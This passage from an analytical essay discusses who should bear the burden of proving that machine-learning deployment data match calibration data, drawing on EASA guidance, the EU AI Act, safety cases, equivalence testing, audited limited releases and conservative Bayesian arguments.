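The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the most detailed official guidance on this subject in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper tells applicants to verify that their data sets are representative, meaning that the data are independent samples from the right distribution over the system's *operational design domain*, the declared conditions under which the system is meant to work. It lists the Z-test, the chi-squared test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as possible methods for simple quantities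 such as altitude, time of day or image brightness.

The guidance places the legal burden of proof on the applicant, but the usual null hypothesis of these tests favours the applicant. The null hypothesis in all three is that the data fit, so an applicant with little data will usually pass. The statistical burden therefore falls on the other side unless someone adds a margin or a power requirement.

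EASA considers that such tests may be too shallow for images and other high-dimensional data, and describes a *distribution discriminator*, which takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The discriminator must return a high probability for data from inside the distribution and a low one for data from outside it. The second requirement is for statistical power, since a function that returned 0.95 for everything would meet only the first.

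How demanding this requirement is depends on which outside data the applicant uses. Almost any method can tell runway photographs from pictures of cats, but a detector that always catches heavy noise can still miss most slight noise. The requirement would mean little unless someone other than the applicant specified the mildest shift that the discriminator must catch. EASA also lists as an advantage that the method needs no labels, but without labels it can't detect a change in the right answers. The guidance is stricter than common practice in asking applicants to set the requirements for a method before choosing it, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards.

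Two applications show how hard the advice is to follow. In an earlier joint project, EASA and Collins Aerospace worked on a system that predicts how long a component will last, and compared the durations of flight phases with prescribed normal distributions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project used only a pass-or-fail result at a fixed significance level, and that the test could reject data that visibly matched the target distribution.

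Stefani and colleagues found the chi-squared test unsuitable for their large sets of simulated near-collisions. Since the guidance gives no numerical thresholds, they propose their own, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the target for each parameter. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as "excellent" and one from 0.05 to 0.15 as "good", which is generally acceptable with a rationale. They state that these thresholds are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

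The thresholds would be too loose for the running case. A rise of 0.2 in normal scores has a divergence of 0.02, well within the "excellent" range, although failures increase by 40%. At a divergence of 0.05, the rise is 0.32 and the failure rate is 16.7%, and at 0.15 the failure rate is 23%. Stefani and colleagues apply the thresholds to inputs such as flight parameters, where the same divergence may do more or less harm. But thresholds based on general conventions about divergence don't take into account how many failures an application can tolerate.

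EASA had commissioned research to fill this gap. The *MLEAP final report* (2024), by the MLEAP Consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. The consortium then tried methods on tables, images and speech. None of them isolated even a subset of those factors, and the work on speech embeddings gave no helpful results. The methods helped structure an assessment, but their results remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. These are the consortium's conclusions, not EASA's official position. They count against any rule that treats one test result as proof of representativeness, whichever side has to produce it.

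EASA's later proposals broaden the framework. According to the EASA terms of reference, the rulemaking task builds on Issue 02. It produced a first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency had not published its responses, and that a second proposal was due to apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also opened Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no human present.

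*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), the agency's summary for other regulators, leaves the burden of proof with the applicant and recommends evidence proportionate to "safety and operational impact". It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they made sure their data sets were representative and how they will detect data drift after deployment. It doesn't specify a margin for an acceptable difference or a minimum power for a test.

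### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect, as far as that purpose requires, the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A calibration set would most naturally count as validation or testing data.

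The Act makes the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market, responsible for meeting these requirements and demonstrating compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. A provider with no evidence of representativeness is therefore in breach on paper, but the burden is lighter in practice. The word "sufficiently" implies a margin, but the Act doesn't state one or name a distance. For most kinds of high-risk system outside regulated products, the provider also does its own conformity assessment. It could treat a non-significant test as sufficient, and the authority would then have to explain why it isn't.

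The provider also writes the system's intended purpose. A narrower purpose is easier to represent with data, and narrowing it is good if the provider actually restricts the system to that purpose.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In aviation, Article 10 works indirectly, through EASA's rules. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

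### Assumptions in safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them, and several AI developers and government institutes have adopted the idea. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer by design, since an incomplete argument doesn't establish safety.

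Whether a developer has to support the claim that deployment matches calibration depends on how the assurance argument records it. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram such arguments, a *goal* is a claim that needs support, while an *assumption* is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. If the developer records "deployment cases are exchangeable with calibration cases" as an assumption, the diagram is complete without any evidence for it. A reviewer should ask for it to be a goal, with the margin, sample and power of any test listed underneath.

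Guidance on machine learning is moving toward placing the burden of proof on the developer. Under AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, developers set and justify requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) sets out a scheme in which the provider connects each claim to evidence, states the remaining risk, and updates the case when operating conditions shift or the model is retrained. The scheme also requires a rule, fixed in advance, for which changes trigger a new evaluation. Without such a rule, the developer would decide after each change whether the old guarantee still applies, and would have an incentive to say that it does.

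*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) recommends that regulators of advanced AI also review "risk cases", which argue that the system is dangerous. For a coverage claim, an outside team could look for the kind of deployment case most likely to fail and estimate how common it is. Sceptics would then carry some of the burden of proof, but the developer's claim would not be accepted just because they found nothing.

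### Reasons to place it on the developer

Developers usually have the calibration data and the history of model updates, and often the deployment logs, while an outsider may have only the published result. A sceptic who had to prove a shift would need data that the developer can refuse to share.

This argument is weaker when a customer runs the system. A hospital may not share its patients' records with the company that built its diagnostic model, and then only the hospital can draw a sample and find the true outcomes. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring a *deployer*, an organization that uses a high-risk system, to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. The developer can still carry the burden of proof, but it may have to require access to labelled samples in its contracts or limit its claim to customers who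 provide them.

Incentives are a stronger reason to put the burden on the developer. Under an equality test, a developer can improve its chance of passing by collecting less data or testing irrelevant features. An equivalence test rewards better work, because more data and better-chosen measurements make a sound deployment more likely to pass. The developer would still want a wide equivalence margin. Drug regulators avoid this problem by setting the margin themselves and publishing it before anyone applies.

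The harm also tends to fall on people other than the company choosing the test. In the cost table, with wrong answers at $100 each, the equality test is the better choice only if the probability of a shift is below 7%. If customers bear 90% of that cost, the company bears only $10 per error and prefers the equality test up to a probability of 57%. An honest company can therefore choose the wrong default by correctly minimizing its own costs. Liability for the full harm would correct this in principle, but customers often never find out that an answer was wrong, and those who do can't easily show that a shift caused it.

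But caution also harms users. If the company delays the system, customers who would have received correct answers keep waiting for them, and they rarely know whom to blame for the delay either.

### Reasons against, and replies

An audit against a 12% ceiling takes about 1,550 labelled cases. A large company can afford this for each deployment, but a small one with 30 customers in different industries might need 30 audits. A strict rule could leave only the largest firms in the market.

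The number of labels needed depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the deployment, so the burden is heaviest, relative to what is at stake, for small deployments. The running case's shift can cause about eight extra failures in a deployment that will handle only 200 tickets, and such a deployment could never supply 1,550 cases to label. It makes sense to exempt deployments this small if a failure does little harm. If a failure could injure someone, the lack of data is a reason to have a person check each output.

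Any margin is a judgment, but an equality test also has a margin, which is just left unstated. The 80% to 125% range for generic drugs is also a convention. It works because it is public, the same for everyone and fixed before the study.

Without further assumptions, no sample can prove that the deployment and calibration distributions of complex inputs are close in total variation. A rule that required this proof would in effect ban every guarantee, however good the system. That is a decisive objection to a rule about inputs, but it doesn't apply to a rule about the failure rate, which a developer can audit.

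Some developers can't get the labels for an audit, and in their case the objection is reasonable. They can still make a conditional claim, such as one that assumes the failure rate within each topic hasn't changed. If the burden of proof is on them, they must state that assumption in the claim so that customers can object to it.

Suppose the staff who now answer tickets get 20% of them wrong. Replacing them with the system would prevent ten failures per 100 tickets if nothing has shifted, and six if the running case's shift has occurred. At 1,000 tickets a week, each week of delay to prove coverage would give customers 60 to 100 more wrong answers. In other settings, waiting for conclusive evidence can cause deaths, as it did with clot-dissolving drugs.

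But this objection is an argument for deploying the system, and the burden of proof here concerns the guarantee. A company can release a system that it believes is better than the current process and say that it has not yet shown that the 90% guarantee holds. The objection is strongest where the law or a contract forbids running any system without a proven error rate. It also depends on the claim that the old process is worse, which needs evidence from the same deployment.

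### Burdens that grow with the stakes

Several rules already adjust the burden of proof instead of fixing it. For drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous, European regulators narrow the acceptable range from 80–125% to about 90–111%. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but the requirements rise with the risk when people rely on unverified output.

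For a coverage claim, a regulator could vary the margin, the error rate of the equivalence test or the quality of the sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) suggests another option. It compares a self-driving car's test scenarios with the conditions the car is expected to meet, using categories such as weather and road type. Because limited data leave the true mix of conditions uncertain, the method estimates representativeness as an interval. An authority could require the whole interval to be acceptable where failures can kill, and most of it where they are only a nuisance. The burden would then increase gradually, without a switch from one null hypothesis to the other.

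### Limited release with audits

A developer who needs deployment labels can get them from a small deployment. The company in the cost example could send 1,550 randomly chosen tickets to the new system, check every answer, and extend the release only if the upper confidence limit for the failure rate is below 12%. If the true rate is 14%, the trial causes about 62 extra failures and almost certainly stops the full release, which would have caused about 4,000 extra failures.

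In a trial, the burden of proof stays with the developer, but delay does much less harm because the system starts working immediately for some customers. The trial tickets have to be a random sample of all the traffic that the final claim will cover. The results of a pilot with one friendly customer depend as much on how typical that customer is as on how well the system works. A trial covers only the period when it runs, so the company has to repeat it or add a monitor to detect later shifts.

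A limited release is appropriate when people can notice and repair failures. If a single failure would be catastrophic, even a small trial is too dangerous unless a person or a backup system can intervene before the output takes effect.

### Conservative arguments from earlier operation

For rare and serious failures, developers often point to a clean record. If a system has handled 10,000 requests without one, they argue, it can safely handle more. A *conservative Bayesian* argument works out the least that such a record supports. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the failure probability, and nobody can defend one in detail. The conservative version asks the developer to defend a single number and assumes the worst about everything else:

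1. Let θ be the confidence, before release, that the system can't fail seriously at all.
2. Put the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure probability q per request.
3. By Bayes' rule, after n requests without a serious failure, the probability of getting through m more is (θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ).
4. Report the smallest value of this expression over all q.

With θ at 90% and 10,000 clean requests, the probability that the next 1,000 requests will also be clean is at least 99.6%, and for the next 10,000 it is at least 97.4%. In both cases the probability is lowest when q is around 1 in 10,000, because a failure that rare could easily have been missed so far and still occur soon.

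*Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops arguments of this kind for self-driving cars. These arguments support expanding a release in steps, each justified by the record so far. The developer still carries the burden of proof, but only has to justify the initial confidence and each next step, which is far less than proving long-term safety before the first journey. For a language model, 90% confidence that serious failure is impossible would be hard to defend, but a similar calculation works with a negligible failure probability instead and gives slightly weaker bounds.

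The calculation is conservative about the prior but not about shift, because it uses the same q for past and future requests. If the company expands into another country and believes there is a 5% chance that requests there are riskier, the assured probability for the next 1,000 requests falls from 99.6% to 94.6%. Raising that figure above 95% requires evidence about the new country, however long the clean record at home grows.
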